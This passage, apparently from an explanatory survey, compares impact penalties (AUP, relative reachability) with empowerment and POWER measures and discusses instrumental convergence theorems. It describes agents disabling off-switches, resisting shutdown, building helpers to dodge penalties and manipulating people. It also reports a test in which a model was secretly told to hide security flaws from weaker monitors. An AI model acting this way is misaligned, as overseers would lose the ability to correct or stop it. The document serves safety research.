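*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* moved the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or for removing red ones. The reward ignores green patterns, which the agent can ruin just by walking past. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

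SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one its own random reward. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They did not design this reward to relate to green cells. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize the number and the rest of training on the penalized task.

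| Task | Side effects, as a share of those of the same learner without a penalty | Task reward, compared with that learner |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The 28% figure may make the method look better than it is. In separate runs on the same easier task, with the same default settings, side effects fell only to just over half, with 98% of the reward. The results also depended on which levels the game generated, and the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

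The study usefully compares AUP with a naive penalty on any change from the starting state. On two of the tasks, the naive penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did. But its agent collected less reward, and it usually got none in the world where yellow cells keep appearing and the starting state is quickly out of date. Under AUP, an agent receives only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside, because the agent could easily push it back.

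Nobody has a good explanation for why one meaningless auxiliary reward is enough. Turner and his co-authors suspect that ruining a pattern lowers the reward the agent can attain under most reward functions, so almost any one of them will reflect the damage. But the theory doesn't predict that four or eight auxiliary rewards would do worse than one, as they did here. In the small grid worlds, the reverse happened. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving entirely.

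### A version that charges only for gains

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the behaviour in both studies as "conservative, option-preserving". He had come to think that broken vases were the smaller problem with much more capable agents, and he told AXRP that the biggest loss would come from an AI system that takes power from people.

A penalty built on auxiliary rewards might miss that. A very capable agent could build a machine that watches it and steps in whenever it starts to pursue an auxiliary reward. Its measured abilities would stay where they were while it became far better at its own task. Turner's later version therefore drops the auxiliary rewards and measures how well the agent could do at the task itself:

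Penalty(s, a) = λ · max( E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V is the best-case value of a state under the task reward, s′ is the state after the action, s″ is the state after doing nothing, and E is the expected value. The max removes losses from the penalty, since an agent already has a reason to avoid becoming worse at its task, and a modest plan may well involve some loss. The numerator leaves out the reward of the present step, so an agent isn't penalized for making widgets, but is penalized if it becomes able to make many more. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step.

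Suppose the task in the master-key example gives a reward of 1 for each day in one of the locked rooms. The agent can earn 100 from tomorrow on whether it takes the key today or tomorrow, so the numerator and the penalty are both 0. The 6 in the original version came entirely from a one-day head start, which this formula ignores. In the variant with the off-switch, the agent can earn 100 from tomorrow on if it disables the switch and 0 if it does nothing. The numerator and denominator are both 100, so the penalty is λ. Since the task is worth up to 100, λ would have to exceed 100 before shutdown became the better choice.

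This version loses most of the protection against side effects. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing the room is no better at moving boxes afterwards, so it gets no penalty for the vase. An agent could also avoid the penalty by building a helper that holds it still for a moment and then pursues the task on its behalf. If acting and doing nothing then lead to the same result, the penalty is 0 from then on. Turner tested the formula only in the off-switch world, where the agent stopped disabling the switch once λ was above 0.125. By 2021 he was leaning towards the view that nobody would find a clean way to adjust what an agent maximizes so that it doesn't take power.

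### Objections to the penalty

The size of the penalty depends heavily on which auxiliary rewards the designer picks. If the set in the master-key example contained only the rewards for the two open rooms, the penalty would be 0 for taking the key and 200 for disabling the off-switch. With only a single reward for being on, the penalties would be 0 and 100. Filan raised the same worry using the example of a room full of gas. People care about the gas's temperature and pressure, and a reward defined on the position of every molecule would measure something else. Turner replied by suggesting that the auxiliary rewards take the same form as the task reward, which already describes the world in terms of useful objects. Results from SafeLife give some support for choosing the form carefully. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula applied to a blurred view of the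 screen, the penalty still removed 48% of the side effects on one task but did little on the others.

AUP also needs a safe way of doing nothing, which some worlds don't have. Turner gave the example of an agent that moves forward along a branching path, where every step closes off the branches it didn't take. He suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to serve whatever goal its designers might give it later. In a small world where the worst the agent can do is wedge a box in a corner, the default could even be to keep as many options open as possible. In the real world, that default would have the agent gather resources, which is not doing nothing. For very capable agents, he had considered a default in which the agent asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then waits for a month or two. If they didn't like the plan, they would shut the agent down, so going ahead without them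 would count as a large gain.

The penalty also measures only the agent's own ability. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the penalty therefore protects the agent's own options.

Passing an off-switch test is a small part of being corrigible, which means being open to human correction. Turner said he wouldn't call a capable AUP agent corrigible, because the penalty does little to stop it from manipulating people into leaving it on. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the penalty a smaller role. His agent has five objectives in strict order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The fourth is a form of AUP for agents that can't observe everything, and it compares the agent's expectations for each auxiliary measure before and after it acts.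 Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities always waits for the human in a one-round game. It waits because the first objective directly rewards waiting, so its acceptance of shutdown no longer depends on how the penalty treats gains.

Someone has to set λ, the weight on the penalty. Turner expected competing companies to each keep lowering it a little to get more work out of their agents, until one of them lowered it too far.

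### Setting the weight from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take the weight out of the designer's hands. The designer chooses instead how often harm may occur, α, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful one. This keeps the rate of harmful actions near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

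They also allow any scores in place of the Q-values, such as ratings by weaker AI models. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's scores for an action and for a cautious default. The proof requires that the default never does harm and that every other action has a penalty above 0.

The main test used 300 real software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated every patch after seeing only the patch, the bug report and four random files from the project.

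| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a hidden flaw | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target it fixed only 2.3 percentage points more bugs than an agent that always played safe, out of a possible gain of 17 points. In one of two text adventure games with moral choices, a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In the other, a 10% target cut them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward.

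A direct comparison with AUP used a grid world in which the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. A fixed λ made the agent wait too long in winter, when there was little to harm. When both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one, and its rate of harm varied far less from run to run.

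Overman and Bayati kept the absolute difference from AUP, although the shutdown argument for it doesn't apply to their scores, which measure how good an action looks to an overseer. If every overseer rates a patch above the minimal one, the absolute difference penalizes the improvement just as it would a fault. Their guarantee also applies to a long-run average, and they say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A target of 1% still allows one harmful action in a hundred, which is too many if that action disables the agent's off-switch.

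## Whether the two measure the same thing

Under one set of assumptions, the drive and the penalty act on a single quantity with opposite signs. Suppose the world is deterministic and both measures consider only where the agent could be after n steps, with no discounting. Suppose also that there is one auxiliary reward for each possible outcome, which gives 1 if the agent ends in that outcome and 0 if it ends anywhere else. The attainable utility under each reward is then 1 if the agent can reach the outcome and 0 if it can't. For an agent that can reach N outcomes:

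sum of attainable utilities = N

empowerment = log₂ N

In the master-key example with a one-day horizon, the agent can reach eight rooms if it took the key and two if it didn't. Taking the key therefore raises the sum from 2 to 8 and empowerment from 1 bit to 3. A designer who used both terms, without scaling the penalty, would add 2β to the agent's reward for the six extra rooms and subtract 6λ. With a two-day horizon, the agent can reach all eight rooms either way, so taking the key changes neither term.

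Even under these assumptions, the two measures don't match exactly. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of rooms the agent can reach, so a second key that opened six more rooms would add only 0.81 bits, while the penalty for picking it up would again be 6. The penalty also depends on which rooms the agent can reach, because it compares the auxiliary rewards one at a time. Suppose an agent holding the master key could swap it for a key to six rooms in the building next door. It could still reach eight rooms, so its empowerment would stay at 3 bits. But six attainable utilities would fall from 1 to 0 and six others would rise from 0 to 1, so the penalty would be 12.

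The sum can also be added to the objective as a reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for being able to complete tasks that people might give it later, each of which is to reach one goal state. A goal that is k steps away counts for γᵏ, so the reward is proportional to N when there is no discounting. Like AUP, this is meant to discourage side effects, since an agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for being able to put flowers in it later.

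### Precision of control and size of impact

Amodei and colleagues argued that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, which is different from how much it changes, and gave two examples. An agent that can press a button to cut the power to a million houses, or leave it alone, has one bit of empowerment from that choice, the same as it would get from a light switch in an empty cupboard. If somebody is writing down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, even if the notes affect nothing else.

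Attainable utility avoids these mistakes only if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary rewards. With one reward per outcome, it makes the first mistake too, because gaining access to the button adds only one reachable outcome, a blackout, and the penalty is 1. With a separate reward for each house being dark, gaining access to the button raises a million attainable utilities from 0 to 1, and the penalty is a million. Empowerment can also overstate the agent's power. In the notebook example, the agent is shut in a room with eight levers that do nothing, and a clerk notes which one it pulls. If the notes count as part of the outcome, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment, as much as the master key would give it. The attainable utility penalty would not count the notes if the auxiliary rewards were for being in particular rooms, but it would if they were for particular notebook entries.

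Empowerment has the practical advantage of a common unit. Salge and colleagues point out that even if an agent gets a completely different body, its empowerment before and after can be compared, because both values are in bits. Attainable utilities have no common unit, which is why AUP needs a scale.

Turner and colleagues object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions. They give no example, and some changes of encoding don't affect empowerment. Adding a second button that opens the same door, for instance, adds no new outcome. Other changes matter because empowerment's horizon is counted in actions. Suppose the agent with the key could go to any room in one action, but now has to turn left or right at three junctions to get there. After one action it can be in only two places, so its one-step empowerment falls from 3 bits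 to 1, although the building and the key are the same. The attainable utility of each room falls much less, from 100 to about 98, because the agent only arrives two steps later.

### POWER

A more detailed comparison uses a relative of attainable utility. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent the goals by a probability distribution over reward functions and define:

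POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the best-case value of state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. The result is the average reward per step that the agent could get from the next step onwards, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

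Suppose each of the eight rooms has its own random reward between 0 and 1, as does being switched off. The best of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so an agent that can always go to its favourite of the eight rooms has a POWER of 8/9. If the agent left the key, it spends the first day in the better of the two open rooms and can go anywhere from the second day on, so its POWER is 0.01 × 2/3 + 0.99 × 8/9.

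| After the first day's action | One-day empowerment | Two-day empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the key | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.889 |
| The agent left the key | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.887 |
| The agent threw the key away | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| The agent is off | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.500 |

One-day empowerment has the same value whether the agent leaves the key or throws it away, and two-day empowerment has the same value whether the agent leaves the key or takes it. POWER ranks all four states sensibly, and it requires no choice of horizon because the discount rate already determines how much a day's delay matters.

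The designer has to choose a distribution instead. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the off state would have the most POWER. With a distribution that treats all rooms alike, POWER also does not depend on which rooms the agent can reach, so swapping the master key for the key next door would leave it unchanged. In that respect POWER is closer to empowerment than to the penalty, which measures change under each reward function separately.

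POWER and empowerment are both calculated as if the agent can find the right actions. Turner and his co-authors point out that one possible policy has a person choose the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person is able to win the lottery. They describe a world where, at one point, the agent has an astronomical number of actions, half leading to one end state and half to another. At a second point, the agent can reach three end states, but two of them each require one particular action that it would almost certainly never find. POWER, like a count of reachable end states, tends to be higher at the second point, although a real agent has more usable choice at the first. Their alternative version of POWER uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the best possible one.

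### Cases where empowerment ranks states wrongly

The appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* presents three small worlds as evidence that POWER is a better measure than empowerment. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent must spend every other day in a lobby and can choose among four rooms on the days between. Starting from the lobby, its empowerment is 2 bits over one day, 0 over two, 2 over three, and so on. POWER does converge. If each location's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a very patient agent can expect 4/5 on days in the best room and 1/2 on days in the lobby, an average of 0.65.

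The other two worlds have starting states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one of them gives the agent more control. The same problem arises in a building with two corridors and two rooms beyond them. In the first layout, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In the second, either corridor leads to either room. In both layouts, the agent can be in two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But if the left corridor and the right room each have a reward of 1, the agent can collect both rewards in the second layout and only one in the first.

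Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring whole itineraries, as generalized empowerment can. They restrict the agent to stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. This fixes both examples. The agent in the lobby has four possible itineraries, or 2 bits, at every horizon. The two layouts now differ, with two itineraries (1 bit) in the first and four (2 bits) in the second. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER because its definition uses the best value an agent can get, which is the focus of Markov decision processes, and because empowerment does not account for the discount rate.

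Later definitions have answered parts of this criticism. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) ends the measurement with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the discount rate sets the horizon. The agent in the lobby then has about 1 bit of empowerment, since it will be in the lobby about half the time when the measurement ends. The two layouts still score the same, because this version also looks at only one final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) counts whole trajectories instead. In its simulations of random environments, however, empowerment and a measure of goal attainment still agreed on the best state only about half the time.

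The counterexamples are therefore objections to measuring only the end of a fixed number of steps, which a designer can change. A harder problem is that information and reward can diverge whatever the horizon. Ji and her co-authors first prove a favourable result, that in worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward function it doesn't yet know. This holds if the possible reward functions vary equally in all directions, so that no kind of goal is more likely than another.

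Both conditions matter. In a world with continuous states and smoothly varying rewards, the paper shows that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless for adapting. For example, a machine that can place a needle at any of a million positions within a millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but a reward that changes gradually over metres is nearly the same at all of those positions. The bound also fails if some kinds of goal are more likely than others. If every possible goal concerns the two open rooms, the master key gives the agent 2 more bits of empowerment over one day but doesn't help it achieve any of those goals.

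### Minimizing empowerment

Amodei and his co-authors proposed penalizing empowerment, but saw that an agent could lower its empowerment by destroying things. Breaking a vase, for example, removes the option of breaking it later. In the master-key example, the agent's two-day empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1 if it throws away the key, and to 0 if it switches itself off, so an agent that minimizes empowerment scores better after either action. The absolute-change penalty is 594 for throwing away the key and 794 for switching off. The two measures differ because a penalty on empowerment depends on how many options the agent has, while AUP depends on how much an action changes them.

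The idea nevertheless came up several times. In an off-the-cuff post in 2017, a forum user noted that DeepMind researchers were maximizing empowerment to help agents explore, and wondered whether minimizing it could keep an agent with a task from pursuing intermediate goals with large effects. One reader replied that this would get in the way of the task, because people want the agent to have large effects on the things the task concerns, and suggested a limit on most dimensions of the outcome but not all.

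Such a limit helps if the agent's influence comes in separate pieces, but often it doesn't. Suppose the agent has work to do in one of the six locked rooms. The designer can exempt that room, but the key that opens it also opens the other five, so the limit would still penalize the agent for taking the key. Someone also has to list the dimensions to exempt, and designers hoped a general penalty would make such lists unnecessary.

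IAFF-User-111, who wrote the post, suggested in a separate discussion that an agent could learn to maximize its potential impact while minimizing its actual impact. It would learn what it could do so that it could avoid doing it, much as people know that a fire could burn down a house without having tried it. In the master-key example, the agent would work out that the key opens six doors and then leave the key alone. IAFF-User-111 had doubts about training an agent to seek influence at all, and thought a conflicting term in the objective might hold the agent back.

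In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, whose crate puzzle became one of the tests of AUP, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) agreed that minimizing empowerment directly would create bad incentives. They suggested minimizing only its irreversible or "destructive" component. One example was the mutual information between the agent's actions and the difference in information, or in value, between the present state and a future one. Presumably throwing away the key would count as destructive and picking it up would not. They did not define the measure precisely and called for more research.

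### Relative reachability

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turns the same concern into a formula. For two states s and x, let reach(s, x) be γᵏ if the agent needs k steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the state after the agent's action and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is:

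relative reachability penalty = average over all states x of max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for every state that has become harder to reach, so the penalty rises with each loss. It gives no credit for states that have become easier to reach. A simpler penalty would measure only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, but it would reach its maximum after the first irreversible change, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred more with no added penalty.

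In the master-key example, we average over the eight rooms and count a room that the agent can enter today as zero steps away. If the agent throws away the key, it loses six rooms that it could have entered tomorrow, so the penalty is 6 × 0.99/8, or about 0.74. If it takes the key, the penalty is 0. These are the decrease-only penalties of 594 and 0 divided by 800. The division by 8 gives the average, and the division by 100 is needed because the agent there kept receiving each auxiliary reward for as long as it stayed in the room. Krakovna and her co-authors state that, in general, reachability is the special case of attainable utility with one reward function per state, provided the agent can collect that reward only once.

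Krakovna and her co-authors found that the two measures behaved much alike in their small grid worlds. With the stepwise baseline, both passed the crate, sushi and vase tests. In the off-switch world, with a baseline in which the agent never acts, each measure kept the agent from disabling the switch only if it penalized gains. They add that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

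They also explain why they did not use empowerment for this purpose. Maximizing it would discourage irreversible damage, because damage closes off options, but it would also give the agent a reason to interfere whenever something else is about to close them off. For example, the agent would have a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the customer eats it. They considered penalizing a fall in empowerment below the baseline instead, but that would miss some side effects, because empowerment stays the same if one option replaces another. If the agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place, it may be able to reach as many states as before. Relative reachability penalizes the loss of every state that involved the sushi, and the new states that involve the vase don't reduce the penalty.

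Any bonus for options creates the same reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues, in their paper on future tasks, say that an agent has an interference incentive if, with no task, it could earn more of the bonus by departing from its default behaviour than by following it. In their example, a world has two states and the default is to move from one to the other. For most distributions of future tasks, the agent does better by staying put. An agent with the plain bonus interfered in their grid worlds, as the theory predicts.

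Krakovna and her colleagues solve this by imagining a second agent that has followed the default from the start, and rewarding the real agent for a future task only once both agents could have finished it. In a deterministic world, each goal then contributes the smaller of the two agents' values for it, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. They prove that in such a world the agent can never gain by interfering.

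The filter also removes the drive towards new options. In the master-key example, the second agent leaves the key on the first day, so a locked room is worth 1 to the agent that took the key but only 0.99 to the second agent. The bonus is 0.99 whether or not the agent takes the key. In the variant with the off-switch, the second agent is off and can't reach any room, so the bonus for every room is 0 whatever the agent does. Disabling the switch therefore brings no reward and no penalty.

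## What each implies about seeking power

An agent may seek power even if nobody has rewarded it for doing so, because power helps with most tasks. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying on and acquiring resources. An empowerment drive rewards the agent for having options, whatever it then does with them, so the drive doesn't depend on whether instrumental convergence is true. An attainable-utility penalty is based on the assumption that the agent may have some reason to gain power, and it reduces the agent's reward when it does.

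### Power as a means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues turned instrumental convergence into theorems. They compare what an agent can do from two different states. For each policy, one can record how often the agent would visit every state, counting later visits for less. Write F(s) for the set of all such records for an agent that starts in state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some relabelling φ, which swaps pairs of states and leaves the others alone, turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s):

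φ · F(s′) ⊆ F(s)

An agent in s then has all the options of an agent in s′ under different names, and perhaps more. The theorem is that in this case

POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′)

where POWER is the normalized average of the best values the agent could get under different reward functions. The word "most" refers to permutations. Take any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. At least as many of the reassignments give s more POWER as give s′ more. A similar result holds for which action is optimal, provided that the two actions lead to parts of the world the agent can't reach any other way.

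In the master-key building with the off-switch, the agent can take the key on the first day and settle in any of the eight rooms, or do nothing and stay off for good. If being off and each of the eight rooms all have different daily rewards, doing nothing is optimal only when being off has the highest. Swapping that reward with any room's reward makes taking the key optimal. Each reward function that makes shutdown optimal therefore has eight counterparts that don't, so staying on is optimal for eight of every nine permutations of the rewards.

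The same reasoning applies to any terminal state (one the agent can never leave), because it offers only one long-run outcome while the rest of the world usually offers several. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, agents that maximize long-run average reward avoid a given terminal state if they can reach other long-run outcomes. In *Pac-Man*, for example, death leads to a game-over screen that never changes. Under most reward functions, the agent does better by continuing to play, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

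An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with 2/3.

The same numbers arise in a building where a very patient agent starts at the entrance and can go to a library or a lobby. From the library it can go on to the lobby, and from the lobby to an office, but it can never go back. It can settle in any of the three. If each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the library gives the agent the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, and the lobby gives it the best of two, which averages 2/3. But unless the library is the best place, going there first just delays the agent by a day. The library therefore has more POWER, which averages how much the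 agent could get, even though going straight to the lobby is best for most goals.

### What the theorems leave open

Power can be useful to an agent that would never go to great lengths to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that nation-states can seek power without wiping out every competitor.

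Thorstad also doubts that counting permutations reveals much about how an agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most permutations favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others. But they thought it might be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

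The count also depends on how one describes shutdown. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the off state in the master-key building became a Dreamland with 100 states, there would be 108 outcomes, and the best one would be in Dreamland for 93% of the permutations. Perhaps most agents would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or perhaps a capable agent would realize that the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

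Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems from optimal agents to any decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it to different outcomes. The imperfection of real agents alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss the theorems. Suppose an agent picks the best of the nine outcomes half the time and otherwise picks one at random. Averaged over all the permutations, it still ends up off only one time in nine. The thesis also proves that the tendency grows with the power at stake. In the example, staying on is optimal for two in three permutations if there are two rooms, and for 99.9% if there are a thousand.

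This doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because training is meant to make some permutations much likelier than others. He argues that language models already understand moral reasons well enough to avoid crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer in a conversation may not match what an agent would do given the opportunity. Turner's thesis makes the related point that an AI may know what people want without pursuing it. But Turner has come to think it a mistake to treat a reward function as an agent's goal, since rewards shape what an agent learns but need not become its goal. If he is right, the theorems support fewer conclusions about trained agents than they seem to.

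In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea on an agent with random desires, which can be about its own choices as well as their results. If the agent makes a single decision between two options, each is equally likely to be the rational one. For example, an agent deciding whether to take some keys might want what is behind the locked doors, but it might just as well dislike carrying keys.

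Over a sequence of decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. For example, an agent might be offered ten prizes, one a day, where taking a prize ends the game and it must take one by the tenth day. If it plans ahead, it takes the first prize only if that is its favourite of the ten, so it waits nine times in ten. But the bias is towards further choices, not survival, so it favours playing Russian roulette if the safe option ends the game and surviving a round brings another choice.

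Gallow also finds that agents with random desires are more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and often more likely to keep their present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the usual argument that agents will keep their desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

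Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He counts an agent as more powerful if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. A dead agent has only one lottery, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing, so survival counts as a convergent goal. Tarsney reaches this result and Gallow does not, partly because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes.

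Most real choices open some options and close others, and then there may be no general answer. One of Tarsney's examples translates into two machines that each send the agent to one of the eight rooms at random. The first lets the agent rule out one room and makes the other seven equally likely. The second lets it give one room a 30% chance and leaves each of the others at 10%.

| Agent's goal | Chance of success with the first machine | Chance of success with the second machine |
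|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular room | 100% | 90% |
| Reach one particular room | 14% | 30% |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always match what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. The instrumental convergence thesis is more informative if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt agents with nearly any goal, unless they already had good prospects or had to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world of many agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, he expects the thesis to predict much less.

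### Options as an end

Empowerment does rank every position, so an agent driven by it can favour power that is of little use for its goal. A machine that lets the agent rule out one room gives it 0.19 bits of empowerment, and a machine that lets it raise one room's chance to 30% gives it 0.15. An agent driven only by empowerment would choose the first machine. If it had work to do in one particular room, it would then be about half as likely to get there as with the second machine.

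Such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, because its empowerment is 0 bits when it is off and above 0 when it is on and can still make a difference. If it can see that some action would keep it on, the drive favours that action. Permuting the rewards doesn't change its empowerment, so the exception for one goal in nine in the master-key building doesn't apply.

A short horizon can keep the agent from anticipating a later loss of options. Suppose an agent with the key will shut down at the end of the fifth day unless it prevents this today. If it considers only where it could be at the end of today, it can reach eight rooms either way and has no reason to act. But designers often give empowerment as a daily reward to an agent that learns to maximize the total. At 3 bits a day and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 300 if the agent stays on forever and 14.7 if it runs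 for five days. This agent would prevent the shutdown, even though each day's empowerment covers only one day.

Some interruptions don't reduce the agent's empowerment, so the drive gives it no reason to resist them. If the agent is off today but on again tomorrow, it can take the key then and end the day in any of the eight rooms. Its two-day empowerment is 3 bits, the same as if it had stayed on.

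The empowerment drive can lead an agent to risk its own destruction. Suppose an action has a one-in-six chance of destroying the agent and otherwise gives it access to 16 rooms, or 4 bits of empowerment. The expected empowerment is 5/6 × 4 = 3.33 bits, so the agent would take the risk rather than safely keep 3 bits.

Whether the drive makes an agent take resources from people depends on how those people behave. Suppose a colleague also needs the master key, and only whoever holds it can enter the locked rooms. Over one day, taking the key from the colleague raises the agent's empowerment by 2 bits and lowers the colleague's by 2. But if the colleague opens any door on request, the agent has 3 bits without holding the key. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings without reducing the others' power.

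People who don't defer to the agent are an obstacle to its empowerment. Suppose that half the time, the colleague sends the agent to a random room instead of the one it chose. The agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.78. The drive gives it a reason to avoid the colleague, or to stop the interference by persuasion or force, even if the interference doesn't harm its task.

An empowerment maximizer wouldn't necessarily get rid of people. Gallow points out that other agents tend to create more decisions. People who respond differently to different actions can also add to the outcomes the agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

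The drive to acquire more also stops once the agent can reach every outcome that its sensors can distinguish. If the sensor reports only which of the eight rooms the agent is in, empowerment is at most 3 bits, and an agent that has reached that limit gains nothing from a second key. It would still lose all 3 bits by shutting down, so it still has a reason to protect what it has. With richer sensors, the limit may be too high to matter. A camera with a million pixels, each black or white, allows up to a million bits.

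POWER also has a limit, the average of the best reward available anywhere. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. A patient agent with an ordinary goal therefore gains little, on average, from getting the key a day early, while an agent rewarded for one-day empowerment receives 2 extra bits for it.

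Even if the critics of instrumental convergence are right, an empowerment drive could make an agent resist shutdown when its goal alone would not. Suppose training has worked, and the agent's task reward is 1 for each day it stays off after being told to shut down. Over 100 days, accepting shutdown is worth 100. If the agent also has an empowerment drive with weight β, taking the key and staying on brings 3β a day, or 300β in total, so it resists shutdown if β is above 1/3. This result doesn't depend on any claim about what most goals have in common.

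The drive also changes what happens in Dreamland. An agent that cares about the value of its states may treat 100 ways of counting sheep as one. An empowerment maximizer ignores that value, so if its sensors can tell the 100 states apart, going there gives it 6.64 bits of empowerment, compared with 3 in the building, and it would enter and never leave. That makes Dreamland a better safeguard against this agent than against the agents Thorstad had in mind, but the agent would do no more work.

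### Making power costly

Turner bases his case for penalizing power on what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. According to this conjecture, if an agent's goals don't match human ones, the best way for it to pursue its goals tends to cause a catastrophe, because it has an incentive to gain power. He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. On AXRP, he said he thought that if a system optimized the whole future, only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe, and that finding one would probably be hard.

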